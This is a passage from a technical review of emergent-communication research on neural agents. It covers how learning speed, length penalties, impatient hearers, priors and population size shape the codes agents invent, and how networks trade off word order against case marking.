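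Cope and McBurney propose that useful signals from outside the pair can help overcome this barrier. Hearers learn to respond to the outside signals, and speakers can then imitate those signals. In Cope and McBurney's simulations, this could help both agents that evolved and agents that learned from rewards.

The speaker in the corridor gains nothing from good signals and bears no cost for sending them, so we can't use the corridor to study how a language responds to speaker costs. Cope and McBurney's game does have speaker costs, but the speaker shares the whole gain, which means the game can't show how a language responds to opposed interests. Both can end without a working language, so a failure to communicate doesn't by itself show that speaker costs were too high.

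### Fast speakers and slow hearers

A speaker and hearer with equal payoffs and no costs may still learn at different speeds. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2022) studied this difference in neural networks in *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication*. The speaker sees one of 256 objects, which vary in four attributes with four possible values each. It sends a message of up to ten symbols from a vocabulary of 20, and the hearer must reconstruct all four attributes. Both networks learn to reduce the hearer's errors, and long messages carry no penalty.

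After each game, an agent updates its network with a probability *p*, which sets its learning speed. In populations of two speakers and two hearers, Rita and colleagues varied *p* from 0.01 to 1 for each role. The ratio of the speakers' speed to the hearers' could therefore range from 1/100 to 100. They measured four properties of the resulting languages:

- Agreement is how similar different speakers' messages for the same object are.
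- Consistency is how predictably a speaker uses the same message for an object. Rita and colleagues measure it by an entropy that corresponds to H(S|R), so a lower value means fewer synonyms.
- Regularity is how closely differences between messages follow differences between objects. If two objects differ only in colour, their messages should differ only a little.
- Generalisation is how accurately hearers reconstruct objects that were not used in training.

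All four measures tended to improve as speakers became faster relative to hearers. Where speakers were fastest relative to hearers, they agreed closely, synonyms almost disappeared, regularity was clearly higher and accuracy on new objects was close to its maximum. The table gives rank correlations, which show how consistently a measure rises or falls with the factor in the column heading, but not by how much. A value of 1 means that the measure always rises with the factor, and −1 that it always falls.

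| Measure | Speed of speakers relative to hearers | Population size, equal speeds | Population size, varied speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.96 | −0.44 | 0.55 |
| Consistency | 0.97 | −0.52 | 0.24 |
| Regularity | 0.63 | −0.15 | 0.21 |
| Generalisation | 0.34 | −0.14 | −0.04 |

Relative learning speed matters because each side adapts to a partner that is also changing. If hearers learn much faster than speakers, they can master almost any code before the speakers change it. Once every message stands for only one object, the speakers earn the maximum reward and have no reason to drop synonyms or make the code more regular. Many different languages can therefore emerge, including very irregular ones.

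If speakers learn much faster, the hearers hardly change between speaker updates, so each speaker can find the few messages that these hearers currently understand best. Different speakers facing the same hearers are likely to find similar messages, which explains the agreement and the lack of synonyms. The explanation of regularity is more tentative. Rita and colleagues cite an earlier finding that regular codes are easier to teach, and suggest that fast speakers settle on codes that slow hearers can learn.

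This also explains why only the ratio matters. Between two updates of a speaker with speed *p*ₛ, a hearer with speed *p*ₕ makes *p*ₕ/*p*ₛ updates on average. Speeds of 1 for the speaker and 0.1 for the hearer give one hearer update for every ten speaker updates, and so do speeds of 0.2 and 0.02. The slower pair needs about five times as many games, but the hearer changes by about the same amount between speaker updates, and the speaker by about the same amount between hearer updates. When Rita and colleagues varied the two speeds together, keeping them equal, none of the four measures changed significantly.

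At a ratio of 1, where speakers and hearers have equal update probabilities, hearers probably still adapt faster. In separate tests, a speaker with 128 hidden units needed about 250 batches to reach 95% accuracy with a fixed hearer, while a hearer of the same size needed about 100 with a fixed speaker. Hearers train on the correct answer, but speakers have to find good messages by trial and error from a reward. Larger networks also learned faster, and giving speakers larger networks than hearers produced similar but weaker trends.

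Unequal numbers can have the same effect. If one speaker serves 100 hearers and plays each game with one of them, it has 100 times as many opportunities to learn as any hearer. In the naming game, by contrast, agreement came sooner when only hearers updated. But speakers in that game chose among their words at random instead of adjusting their messages to suit their hearers, as the speakers here do.

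Learning speed is a setting of the training procedure and doesn't measure speaker or hearer costs. A hearer that seldom updates does no more work to interpret a message than one that updates after every game. A slow learner can also speak with little effort once it has learned how. Changing its network to adapt to a slow hearer doesn't reduce the speaker's reward either.

The languages of fast speakers are simple because they are regular and have few synonyms, not because they have few messages. If each of the 256 objects has its own single message, H(S) is 8 bits however regular the messages are. Such a language gives new hearers less to learn, but the speaker still makes as many of the choices that H(S) measures.

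### When a larger population helps

Studies of human languages and laboratory groups have found that larger communities tend to develop simpler and more systematic languages. Neural agents had not shown this pattern reliably, and Rita and colleagues confirmed this in populations of up to 20 speakers and 20 hearers, where all agents learned at the same speed. As the populations grew, agreement and regularity hardly changed, while consistency and generalisation got worse.

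They then gave each agent its own learning speed, drawn at random. As the populations grew from two speakers and two hearers to 20 of each, agreement and consistency rose from low levels to nearly their maximum, and regularity increased by 22% on average. Generalisation stayed about the same. The standard deviation between runs also fell, to a tenth of its earlier value for agreement, a fifteenth for consistency and half for regularity.

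One explanation Rita and colleagues offer is that a larger population is more likely to include extreme learners, especially very slow hearers. If one hearer in ten is very slow, the chance of including at least one is 19% in a population with two hearers and 88% in one with 20. Every speaker sometimes meets the slow hearer and has to use messages that hearer can learn. But a larger population is also more likely to include slow speakers and fast hearers, which should have the opposite effect. Varying only the hearers' speeds, and then only the speakers', would show which extremes matter.

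The greater stability of larger populations has a simpler explanation. With only two speakers and two hearers, chance can easily make the speakers learn much faster or slower than the hearers, which changes the language. In a larger population, the average learning speeds vary less from one draw to the next.

The effect also depends on how much agents differ. When Rita and colleagues halved the spread of these differences, agreement and consistency rose more slowly with population size, and regularity hardly rose. With very large differences, populations of ten speakers and ten hearers had almost 200% more agreement and about 10% better generalisation than populations of two speakers and two hearers.

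Even the large mixed populations scored below the best small ones, in which two fast speakers talked to two slow hearers. A larger population therefore isn't necessary for a more regular language in this model. It mainly makes a favourable combination of learning speeds more likely. Rita and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what a network's training speed corresponds to in people, so it is uncertain whether the same mechanism operates in human communities.

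## Neural agents for whom length is first free and then priced

The fast speakers and slow hearers of the previous section could use up to ten symbols per message without penalty. Without a reason to keep messages short, small neural networks use nearly as many symbols as the rules allow. Researchers have since penalized length in several ways, and it is not always obvious whether the penalty falls on the speaker or the hearer.

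### The commonest inputs get the longest messages

In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019) tested whether two networks would arrive at the law of abbreviation by themselves. The speaker receives one of 1,000 inputs, which have no properties that a message could describe. Their frequencies follow Zipf's rank-frequency law, so the most common input comes up 13% of the time and the rarest a thousand times less often. The speaker writes its message one symbol at a time and stops at a special end symbol or at the maximum length, 30 in the main runs. The hearer reads the whole message and then assigns a probability to each of the 1,000 inputs.

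Both agents are small LSTMs, networks that process a sequence step by step and carry an internal state from one step to the next. They share a cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the hearer gave to the correct input. The loss is 1 bit if that probability is ½ and zero if it is 1. The loss has no term for message length.

Very short messages would be enough to distinguish the inputs. With an alphabet of 40 symbols, one message consists of the end symbol alone, 39 have two symbols and 1,521 have three. If the most common inputs got the shortest messages, the average length, weighted by frequency, would be 2.29 symbols, but the trained networks averaged 29.40.

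| Alphabet size | Shortest possible code | Random typing | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.55 | 7.56 | 26.98 |
| 10 | 2.82 | 11.27 | 26.73 |
| 40 | 2.29 | 21.30 | 29.40 |
| 1,000 | 1.86 | 29.67 | 29.98 |

Random typing picks symbols at random until it hits the end symbol, and starts again if the message is already in use. By the same measure, the 1,000 most common English words average 3.68.

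The agents also reversed the law of abbreviation, giving messages of the full 30 symbols to the most common inputs and somewhat shorter ones only to rarer inputs. The reversal was statistically significant for alphabets of 5, 10 and 40 symbols. With an alphabet of 1,000 symbols, almost every message was as long as possible, however common the input. Chaabouni and colleagues note that a large survey of human and animal communication had found no code with a significant reversal.

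These codes worked very well for communication. The results include only runs in which the hearer identified more than 99% of the inputs. On average, about half of the runs met this threshold.

### Where the length comes from

Untrained speakers showed no built-in tendency to write long messages. They chose every symbol with equal probability, as in random typing. With a small alphabet, random typing obeys the law of abbreviation, because short messages are the most likely and the inputs that come up first, mostly the common ones, use them up. Training with a hearer reversed this pattern, so that common inputs tended to get longer messages than rare ones.

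Chaabouni and colleagues therefore fed messages from several sources to 50 untrained hearers and measured how far apart the messages left the networks' internal states. States further apart should be easier to learn to distinguish. The long messages of trained speakers produced the most widely separated states, while words from natural languages were hard to tell apart. Random typing came close to the trained speakers only with the alphabet of 1,000 symbols, where its messages are almost as long as theirs. This suggests that length itself helps, although the trained messages also differ in other ways, such as often repeating a symbol.

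The test doesn't show why the most common inputs get the longest messages. One possible reason is that an input seen 13% of the time accounts for much of the average loss, so the two agents gain most by making that input easy to recognise.

Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, show how a hearer's habits can shape a code even if every message is already unambiguous. They prove that the loss in such games has two parts:

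loss = H(R|S) + gap.

The first part, the remaining uncertainty, is zero whenever each input has its own message, whether that message has three symbols or 30. The second part, the gap, measures how far the hearer's guesses are from those of an ideal hearer who knows the speaker's code perfectly. Length can therefore affect the loss of an unambiguous code only through the gap. Long messages help because the hearer is still learning, and they would not help an ideal hearer.

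Most of the symbols seem to be padding. *LazImpa* (Rita, Chaabouni and Dupoux, 2020) repeated the experiment and then replaced single symbols at random to see whether the hearer's guess changed. Messages averaged 29.6 symbols, but only 3.33 of them affected the guess, and these came at the very end. Without the rest, the messages would have obeyed the law of abbreviation and come close to the shortest possible code.

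This test may underestimate how much the hearer uses the padding. If a message repeats a symbol ten times, replacing one copy may change nothing, even though the hearer relies on the repetition as a whole.

### Charging the speaker by the symbol

Chaabouni and colleagues next made length costly by adding a penalty to the loss:

new loss = cross-entropy + α|m|,

where |m| is the number of symbols in the message and α is the price of each. With 40 symbols and a price of 0.5, the weighted average length fell from 29.40 to 7.22, and the law of abbreviation appeared. The 40 commonest inputs got messages of increasing length, and the rest got messages of roughly similar length. The code was still about twice as long as English.

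Fewer runs succeeded as the penalty on message length rose. With an alphabet of 1,000 symbols, a penalty of 1 produced messages close to the shortest possible, but at higher penalties the networks failed to learn to communicate.

A rough calculation shows why. A hearer that ignores the messages and guesses from the frequencies has an average loss of about 5.2, in the natural-logarithm units usual in such training. With a penalty of 1 per symbol, a perfect code that averages more than about six symbols therefore gives a higher total loss than sending the end symbol alone. Untrained speakers with a large alphabet start with messages of nearly 30 symbols. They can lower the loss at once by falling silent, but it takes longer to find a good short code. Cope and McBurney's pairs faced a similar barrier when a new code had to earn more than silence.

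### A lazy speaker and an impatient hearer

Rita and colleagues avoided this barrier by delaying the speaker's length penalty, and they gave the hearer its own cost. They call the system LazImpa, for "lazy" and "impatient". The game again has 1,000 inputs, 40 symbols and a maximum message length of 30.

The lazy speaker's loss is

α|m|, with α = accuracy⁴⁵ / 10.

When the hearer identifies 90% of the inputs correctly, weighted by frequency, the length penalty is only 0.0009 per symbol. It rises to 0.064 at 99% and to 0.1 at 100%. The pair can therefore experiment with long messages first, and faces a substantial penalty for them only once it communicates well.

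The impatient hearer guesses after every symbol, not just at the end. If the message has *T* symbols and ℓₖ is the cross-entropy of the guess after symbol *k*, its loss is the average over all these guesses:

(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_T) / *T*.

An ordinary hearer's loss is just the last term, ℓ_T. The total loss in LazImpa is the sum of the lazy and impatient losses, and both networks learn to reduce it.

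| Speaker | Hearer | Average length | Where the information sits | Law of abbreviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 29.6 | End | Reversed |
| Lazy | Ordinary | Close to 30 | End | Absent |
| Ordinary | Impatient | About 20 | Beginning | Present |
| Lazy | Impatient | 5.49 | Beginning | Present |

The averages in this table weight every input equally. By that measure, the shortest possible code averages 2.96, and the common words of four natural languages average 5.46.

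The impatient hearer is the clearest case so far of a hearer's own cost favouring brevity. By itself, with no penalty for length, it shortened messages by about a third and restored the law of abbreviation. But its effect is indirect, as the compass directions show. Suppose a speaker has two ordinary symbols and an end symbol. One symbol narrows the four directions to two, and a second identifies the direction. The speaker can also add filler symbols that carry no information about the direction.

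| Message | Hearer's loss after each symbol, in bits | Ordinary loss | Impatient loss | Impatient loss plus 0.1 per symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filler | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| Two fillers first | 2, 2, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Two fillers last | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

An ordinary hearer does equally well with all three messages. For an impatient hearer, filler at the beginning raises the loss because it delays the correct guess. Filler at the end lowers the loss because the later guesses are all correct and bring the average down. The impatient loss therefore moves the information to the front without removing the filler. The speaker's length penalty can then remove the filler safely, because the hearer no longer needs the symbols that are cut.

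The formula doesn't explain why an impatient hearer alone kept messages to about 20 symbols. Perhaps a hearer that benefits from every early guess learns the code sooner, so the pair succeeds before its messages reach the limit. Ordinary agents communicated successfully only after their messages had grown beyond about 25 symbols.

The formula does fit the uninformative symbols that remained in LazImpa's messages. The messages averaged about 4.5 symbols before the end symbol, and only 2.67 of those were informative. The uninformative ones came last, and the hearer could usually guess correctly before reaching them.

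The hearer's impatience could change the language only because the speaker was trained on the same loss. If Rita and colleagues had trained the speaker on the hearer's final guess alone, training would not have favoured putting the information first. In Jäger's model, by contrast, the hearer's listening time does not count against the speaker.

Rita and colleagues conclude that an efficient code needs both a lazy speaker and an impatient hearer. Their evidence supports this only when the penalty on length depends on accuracy. With an ordinary hearer, the information was at the end of the message, so cutting symbols made the hearer fail. The penalty then fell along with accuracy, and the speaker went back to long messages. Chaabouni and colleagues had already shortened messages considerably with an ordinary hearer and a fixed penalty, though more runs failed. Impatience did make training smoother,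 so its main benefit may be that agents reach a short code more reliably.

The close match with natural languages (5.49 and 5.46) is also less striking because it depends on the number of symbols. LazImpa's messages averaged 7.91 with 20 symbols instead of 40, and 10.82 with ten. Rita and colleagues chose 40 because it is close to the alphabet sizes of the languages in the comparison, but they had no similar reason for the strength of the penalty.

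Zhang, Verhoef and colleagues (2026) found in *Factors Influencing the Emergence of Dependency Length Minimization in Neural Agent Simulations* that an impatient hearer can change word order too. Small recurrent networks learned artificial languages in which the words that depend on a verb could stand close to it or further away. They learned to use both orders equally often and then communicated with each other. Speakers with an impatient hearer came to use the closer order more often than speakers with an ordinary one, by 35 percentage points in verb-first languages and 48 in verb-last languages.

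With noise or smaller speaker networks, speakers tended to put short phrases before long ones, which keeps related words together only in languages where the verb comes first. Zhang and colleagues also rewarded the speaker for the hearer's early guesses, so here too the speaker shared the hearer's cost.

### A price hidden in the prior

A length cost can also follow from assumptions about messages that are built into a model before training. Ueda and Taniguchi (2023), in *Lewis's Signaling Game as beta-VAE For Natural Word Lengths and Segments*, compare the signalling game to a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to turn data into a compact code and reconstruct the data from it. Training penalises codes that depart from a prior, which is a probability distribution over possible codes. In the signalling game, the speaker encodes, the hearer reconstructs, and the messages are the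 codes.

Ueda and Taniguchi show that the ordinary game corresponds to a prior that makes every message equally likely. This prior favours long messages, because with an alphabet of 40 symbols, each extra symbol multiplies the number of possible messages by 39. About 97% of all messages therefore have the maximum length. A penalty of α|m| corresponds instead to a prior in which each message's probability is proportional to e^(−α|m|). Each extra symbol then divides a message's probability by e^α but still multiplies the number of possible messages by 39. Shorter lengths are therefore more likely overall only if α is greater than ln 39, or about 3.66.

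Ueda and Taniguchi suggest that the uniform prior helps to explain the long messages, in addition to the earlier explanation that the networks have their own biases. But a uniform prior adds the same constant to every message's score, so it favours long messages only when combined with a term that rewards the speaker for varying its messages, which these experiments include to encourage exploration. A speaker that spreads its choices over all possible messages will mostly choose long ones, because most of them are long.

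The threshold of 3.66 doesn't apply to the earlier experiments either. Chaabouni and colleagues obtained short messages with a length penalty of only 0.5. The reward for variety in their game has a different form, which may be why a lower penalty was enough.

Ueda and Taniguchi then replace the fixed prior with one that the hearer learns. Their hearer contains a small language model that predicts each symbol from the ones before it. The pair maximises the average of

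log *p*(input | message) + β log *P*(message) + βH,

where *P* is the probability that the hearer's language model gives to the message, H is the entropy of the speaker's choice among messages for the input, and β is a weight. The first term measures how well the hearer understands. The second is the negative of the message's surprisal, multiplied by β. Surprisal is high for messages that the hearer did not expect, and psycholinguists use it to estimate how much effort people need to process a sentence.

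This makes the penalty a hearer cost. The simple penalty α|m| can also be read in two ways, as a speaker's dislike of producing symbols or as the effort of a hearer who finds every symbol equally surprising. The networks would learn the same code in either case, so the penalty doesn't show whose effort it represents.

Surprisal is not quite a price on length, however. A long run of filler costs almost nothing if the hearer can predict it. If the hearer and its language model have learned perfectly, the average of the whole expression is

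−H(R|S) − β[H(R) − H(R|S)].

When β is 1, this equals −H(R) for every code, including one that gives the hearer no information. The least-effort model has a similar tie when both costs have equal weight. Ueda and Taniguchi start with β far below 1 and raise it towards 1 during training, so the networks learn to communicate before the full penalty applies, as in LazImpa.

In a test with the same 1,000 inputs and maximum length as before, common inputs tended to get shorter messages. Since length wouldn't matter to a perfect hearer, this must come partly from how the networks learn. Larger alphabets led to longer messages, even though extra symbols should make shorter ones possible. According to Ueda and Taniguchi, an untrained network with 40 symbols produces the end symbol about once in 40 steps, so its messages start long and tend to stay long.

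They also point out that when the fixed length penalty is above the threshold and messages have no maximum length, the corresponding prior is a form of random typing, which produces the law of abbreviation without minimising effort. The law is therefore weak evidence that a speaker has learned to economise. Comparing the average message length with that of the shortest possible code is a better measure.

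### Paying for words in larger models

These networks are all tiny by current standards, and their bias towards long messages may not extend to other designs. Chaabouni and colleagues left transformers, the architecture of today's large language models, for later work. Large models also start out with a human language, so the question in their case is whether they can learn to use fewer of its words.

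Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, trained Gemma-3-12B, a model that handles images and text, to describe one of four images to a hearer. In simulated games, the speaker produced four descriptions of the target, and another model guessed the image from each. Training then favoured the shortest successful description over any that were longer or had failed. Unlike the penalty α|m|, this rule doesn't need a weight for length relative to accuracy, because it always favours a successful description over a failed one.

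The trained model then described photographs to people in games where each image came up several times. It used the history it shared with the hearer to shorten its descriptions by 41% over a game, while success rose by about 15%. A model trained only for success used 7% more words by the end, and one trained only for brevity used fewer words but was harder to understand.

Shorter descriptions also saved the hearers time. By the end of the game, people responded faster to the model trained on both goals than to the one trained only for success, but the success-only model remained more accurate.

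Some recent systems save symbols without such training. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that models develop small, readable lexicons when the goal is an efficient language. In Xiao, Zhou and colleagues' *SANEmerg* (2026), the limit is the bandwidth of the network between the agents, which is a cost of the channel and not of either agent's effort.

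### Short codes that meet harder inputs

A short message that is sufficient in training can be too vague later. "Dog" identifies the right picture among cars and aeroplanes, but not among other dogs. Samiei, Jamalkhah and Soleymani Baghshah (2026), in *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts*, tested how well such codes work on harder inputs. Their speakers learned to identify one image among 32 with messages of three or four symbols from a vocabulary of ten. These limits were fixed, so the speakers were not penalised for length.

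In the tests, the hearer chose among 100 images. With images like those in training, a standard pair was right 87% of the time on handwritten digits and 86% on photographs from ImageNet. Accuracy fell to 26% when each image showed two digits instead of one, and to 31% when all the photographs came from the same category.

Samiei and colleagues then tried two remedies with speakers that had first learned a code by talking to themselves. These speakers can check a message with an internal hearer before sending it. One remedy allowed longer messages. The other also let the speaker adjust how it wrote messages until its internal hearer could tell the images apart. The actual hearer stayed the same.

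| Images | Familiar difficulty | Harder | Harder, longer messages | Harder, adapted speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 90.1% | 42.0% | 48.1% | 59.4% |
| Coloured shapes | 88.7% | 47.9% | 47.6% | 55.9% |
| ImageNet photographs | 89.7% | 42.7% | 43.9% | 71.1% |
| COCO photographs | 89.3% | 49.7% | 50.4% | 66.5% |

Longer messages alone helped little, because the speakers had never learned to use the extra symbols. Adapted speakers did better on all four sets of images, but they were still much less accurate than at the familiar difficulty.

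Samiei and colleagues describe the tendency to compress information as a serious liability when conditions change. Their experiment shows that the codes were fragile, but it doesn't show that brevity was the cause. Four symbols from a vocabulary of ten allow 10,000 different messages, far more than were needed for the 100 images. The speakers had learned which distinctions mattered in training, and the harder tests depended on different ones. Images with two digits were also new to both agents, so perception may have failed as well as communication. To isolate the effect of brevity, one would have to train the same agents with different length limits or penalties and give them all the same harder tests.

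The remedy makes more work for the speaker. An adapted speaker may revise its way of writing hundreds of times before it sends a message, and in the main version of the method it also needs to see the images that the hearer will choose from. On the digits, this took about 44 milliseconds per image, compared with 0.15 without adaptation. The hearer's only extra work was to read ten symbols instead of four.

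## Neural learners choosing between word order and case marking

Most of the neural agents described so far invented their own codes. Other researchers first teach neural networks small ready-made languages and then observe how the networks change them. These languages have two ways of showing who did what to whom, word order and case marking, so speakers can sometimes save words by dropping one.

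### What a marker is worth

Suppose a language puts the verb last, and a speaker says "Tom Jerry chase". The hearer knows that Tom is chasing Jerry if the subject always comes first, but can't tell who is chasing whom if either noun can come first. A case marker, a word or ending that shows a noun's role, removes the ambiguity. In "Tom Jerry mk chase", the word "mk" marks Jerry as the object, so "Jerry mk Tom chase" means the same thing.

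Here, a simpler language is one with fewer markers. The table shows how much effort markers add for the speaker and save the hearer if both nouns are equally likely to be the subject.

| Language | Words per sentence | Uncertainty about who did what |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order, no markers | 3 | 0 bits |
| Fixed order, two thirds of objects marked | 3.67 | 0 bits |
| Free order, no markers | 3 | 1 bit |
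| Free order, two thirds of objects marked at random | 3.67 | 0.33 bits |
| Free order, objects marked only when they come first | 3.5 | 0 bits |

The speaker can drop every marker without making the hearer's task harder if word order is fixed, but if order is free, the hearer then has to guess which noun is the subject. The last row is a compromise, in which the hearer can infer from a missing marker that the subject came first.

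Russian, Tamil and Turkish have flexible word order and rich case marking, while English and Chinese have more fixed order and little or no case marking. Koplenig, Meyer and colleagues (2017), in *The statistical trade-off between word order and word structure*, compared Bible translations in almost 1,200 languages. Languages that conveyed more information through word order tended to convey less through the internal structure of words. *Cross-Linguistic Trade-Offs and Causal Relationships Between Cues to Grammatical Subject and Object* reports a strong inverse correlation between case marking and rigid order in thirty languages. It cautions that speakers can save effort by dropping markers only after other changes have made them unnecessary.

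To look for a cause in individual learners, Fedzechkina, Newport and Jaeger taught 40 people one of two invented languages in *Balancing Effort and Information Transmission During Language Acquisition* (2016). Both languages used case markers on 67% of objects. One always used subject-object-verb order (SOV), while the other used SOV and object-subject-verb (OSV) equally often. After three days, learners of the flexible language used significantly more markers than learners of the fixed one. The neural simulations are meant to reproduce this result.

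### Short messages that nobody has to understand

Lian, Bisazza and Verhoef (2021), in *The Effect of Efficient Messaging and Input Variability*, tested whether a preference for short messages would be enough. Their networks described paths on a grid. "Up 2 left 3 down 1" means two steps up, three left and one down. Markers could number the phrases, as in "m1 up 2 m2 left 3 m3 down 1", which let the phrases come in any order. Of the three basic languages, one had fixed order with markers, one had fixed order without markers, and one had free order with markers.

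Each network learned to speak and interpret from sentences that the previous generation's network produced. To favour brevity, the older network sampled three, five or eight sentences for a path and taught the shortest. Lian and colleagues expected a language with both fixed word order and case markers to lose its markers over ten generations, but speakers began to leave out whole phrases instead. Each new network still imitated its teacher well, but hearers' accuracy collapsed.

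The selection rule is based only on the number of words, not on what they convey. The full sentence with markers has nine words. Dropping the three markers leaves six, but so does dropping the last phrase and its marker, and that loses the final step of the path. Since the original language always used markers, most of the shorter sentences a speaker produced were probably mistakes, and the rule selected them.

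In another test, the first generation learned a mixture of all three languages, so it already knew correct sentences without markers. With no preference for brevity, the mixture stayed fairly stable for 20 generations. When speakers chose the shortest of three sentences, the fixed-order language without markers became dominant, and within two generations sentences were as short as they could be while remaining intelligible. Lian and colleagues had hoped for this efficient result, but it didn't last. Speakers kept choosing the shortest sentence, and after about five generations the language started to become unintelligible. Halving the number of examples each generation learned from didn't produce a more regular language either.

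### A reward for being understood

Lian, Bisazza and Verhoef (2023), in *Communication Drives the Emergence of Language Universals in Neural Agents*, introduced a framework called NeLLCom, short for Neural-agent Language Learning and Communication. A speaker and a hearer, each a small recurrent network, first learn one of the two languages from the human experiment, with ten characters and eight actions. This gives 720 possible scenes. The speaker then describes scenes to the hearer, and both learn to maximise a shared reward:

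reward = log *p*(subject | sentence) + log *p*(object | sentence) + log *p*(action | sentence),

where each *p* is the probability that the hearer gives to the correct answer. At this stage, the speaker may depart from the language it learned.

Learning alone didn't produce the trade-off. The 20 speakers of each language reproduced the proportions they had been taught, except that speakers of the fixed-order language used slightly more markers. When they communicated, speakers of the fixed-order language kept the order and steadily dropped markers. Sentences became shorter in 17 of 20 pairs, compared with 14 of 20 learners in the human experiment. In the flexible language, marking fell less, to about 55%, and OSV became twice as common as SOV, whereas most human learners kept both orders and used markers more systematically.

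Pairs differed widely in how they handled the flexible language. One settled on OSV and marked nearly every object, which took 3.91 words per sentence and left 0.08 bits of uncertainty. Another dropped most markers without settling on an order, which took 3.19 words but left 0.77 bits. Only one pair both saved words and avoided ambiguity. It used SOV 76% of the time and kept most of its markers for OSV, averaging 3.39 words per sentence with 0.09 bits of uncertainty.

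Hearers' accuracy on new scenes in the flexible language rose from 38.7% to 61.5%. Lian and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the language became less ambiguous, but ambiguity can't explain most of the initial errors. A perfect hearer would understand the marked two thirds of sentences and guess half of the rest correctly, for an accuracy of 83%. The networks probably also got better at handling new scenes. Most pairs' communication broke down late in training, so the trade-off belongs to a stage of training rather than to a stable final language.

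The reward explains why speakers keep markers when order is free. An unmarked sentence then leaves the hearer with even odds for each role, which lowers the reward by 2 bits. The reward doesn't explain why speakers drop markers when order is fixed, since a perfect hearer understands the sentence either way and extra words aren't penalised. Lian and colleagues suggest that the agents make the language more systematic wherever this doesn't harm communication. But if two thirds of objects have markers, marking all of them would be as systematic as marking none. Perhaps shorter sentences are easier for these networks to produce and interpret, although networks that invent their own codes tend to use long messages.

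For people, the speaker's effort matters. Fedzechkina and Jaeger (2020), in *Production efficiency can cause grammatical change*, had 120 people learn similar languages and describe videos by clicking on words, and varied how many extra clicks a marker required. The table shows how often people marked objects after being taught to mark 67% of them.

| Extra clicks for a marker | Fixed order | Flexible order |
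|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 71% |
| One | 43% | 64% |
| Two | 45% | 63% |

The trade-off appeared only when markers took extra effort. A second click made no further difference, possibly because people learned the two clicks as a single routine. These participants had no partner who needed to understand them. The neural agents showed the trade-off with a hearer but no explicit speaker cost, so the similar results may have different causes.

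### Speakers who also listen

Each NeLLCom network could either speak or listen, but not both. In *NeLLCom-X* (Lian, Verhoef and Bisazza, 2024), each agent has a network for speaking and another for listening. The two networks share their representations of words and meanings, and the agent regularly practises by talking to itself. Without this practice, agents that started with opposite word orders learned to understand each other but not themselves. For example, one might say only SOV sentences while its partner said only OSV ones.

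When agents talked only to themselves, the earlier results largely reappeared. In the fixed-order language, marking fell from 67% to 50%, and the agents still understood 95% of their own sentences. In the flexible language, they marked 70% of objects in OSV sentences but only 35% in SOV sentences.

For most of the later experiments, Lian and colleagues used a more neutral language, with both orders equally common and half of the objects marked. How an agent's use of this language changed depended on its partner. An agent paired with one that used SOV 80% of the time and marked only 20% of objects moved towards SOV and dropped markers. An agent whose partner used both orders equally but marked 80% of objects came to use more markers.

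Lian and colleagues also placed agents in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 20 and gave each agent about the same amount of practice. If one member of a group always uses SOV and another always uses OSV, a hearer who can't tell them apart still needs markers, even though each speaker is consistent. They therefore measured whether groups with more varied word order also used more markers. The correlation was 0.32 in pairs and rose with group size to 0.73 in groups of 20. Doubling the training time for pairs raised it only to 0.33.

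This suggests that larger groups are better at avoiding redundant markers, but the evidence is weak because there were only ten groups of 20, compared with 100 pairs. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.5 for the pairs and from about 0.2 to 0.9 for the largest groups.

Even when word order is free, a hearer doesn't need a case marker if the nouns make the roles obvious. If the nouns are "Alice" and "cake" and the verb is "eat", Alice must be the subject. Spanish marks objects selectively in this way, with "a" before "la actriz" ("the actress") but not before "la película" ("the film") when either is the object of "see". In *Simulating the Emergence of Differential Case Marking with Communicating Neural-Network Agents*, Lian, Bisazza and Verhoef (2025) gave agents 20 nouns, ten of which could be subject or object and ten of which had only one possible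 role.

Learning alone again changed nothing. During communication, the agents used fewer markers overall but kept more of them in sentences where either noun could have been the subject. This difference was small in the language modelled most closely on the human experiment, where agents resolved ambiguity mainly by settling on one word order. People in the corresponding experiment used more markers once they had to communicate. The agents thus adapted their marking to the hearer's needs, but relied on word order more readily than people did.

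### Keeping related words close together

Word order also affects how long a hearer waits to connect words that belong together. The distance between such words is called dependency length. The table gives the total distance, in words, from the verb to "Tom" and to "Jerry" when Jerry is by a frozen river.

| Verb | Short phrase first | Long phrase first |
|---|---|---|
| First | chase Tom Jerry by frozen river: 3 | chase Jerry by frozen river Tom: 6 |
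| Last | Tom frozen river by Jerry chase: 6 | frozen river by Jerry Tom chase: 3 |

Speakers of verb-first languages tend to put short phrases before long ones, while speakers of verb-last languages such as Japanese tend to do the reverse. Both habits keep the verb close to the words that depend on it. Zhang and colleagues used NeLLCom to study what might cause these habits. In the languages they tested, each noun's form showed its role, so the meaning was clear in either order.

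In the first experiment, the long phrase could belong to the subject or the object. Each pair of agents settled on a single word order, and distances were short in only about half of their sentences, because a speaker who always puts the subject before the object can't also put the short phrase first every time. People in a similar experiment shortened distances even when this meant varying their word order.

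Zhang and colleagues then removed this conflict by giving the long phrase to the same noun in every scene. In the verb-first language, speakers chose the shorter distance in 89% of sentences. In the verb-last language, they came to choose the longer one more often than not, because they put the short phrase first in both languages. This habit was stronger in the verb-first language when the speaker networks were smaller or when noise hid a tenth of the words from the hearer. In the verb-last language, noise slightly weakened it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a short phrase is easier to start with for a network that produces a sentence word by word. If so, the habit makes production easier for the speaker, but they didn't examine the networks' internal states to check.

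Only the impatient hearer described earlier made short distances more common in both languages, so the pressure for short distances came from the hearer. With this hearer, nearly all sentences in the verb-last language had the shorter distance.

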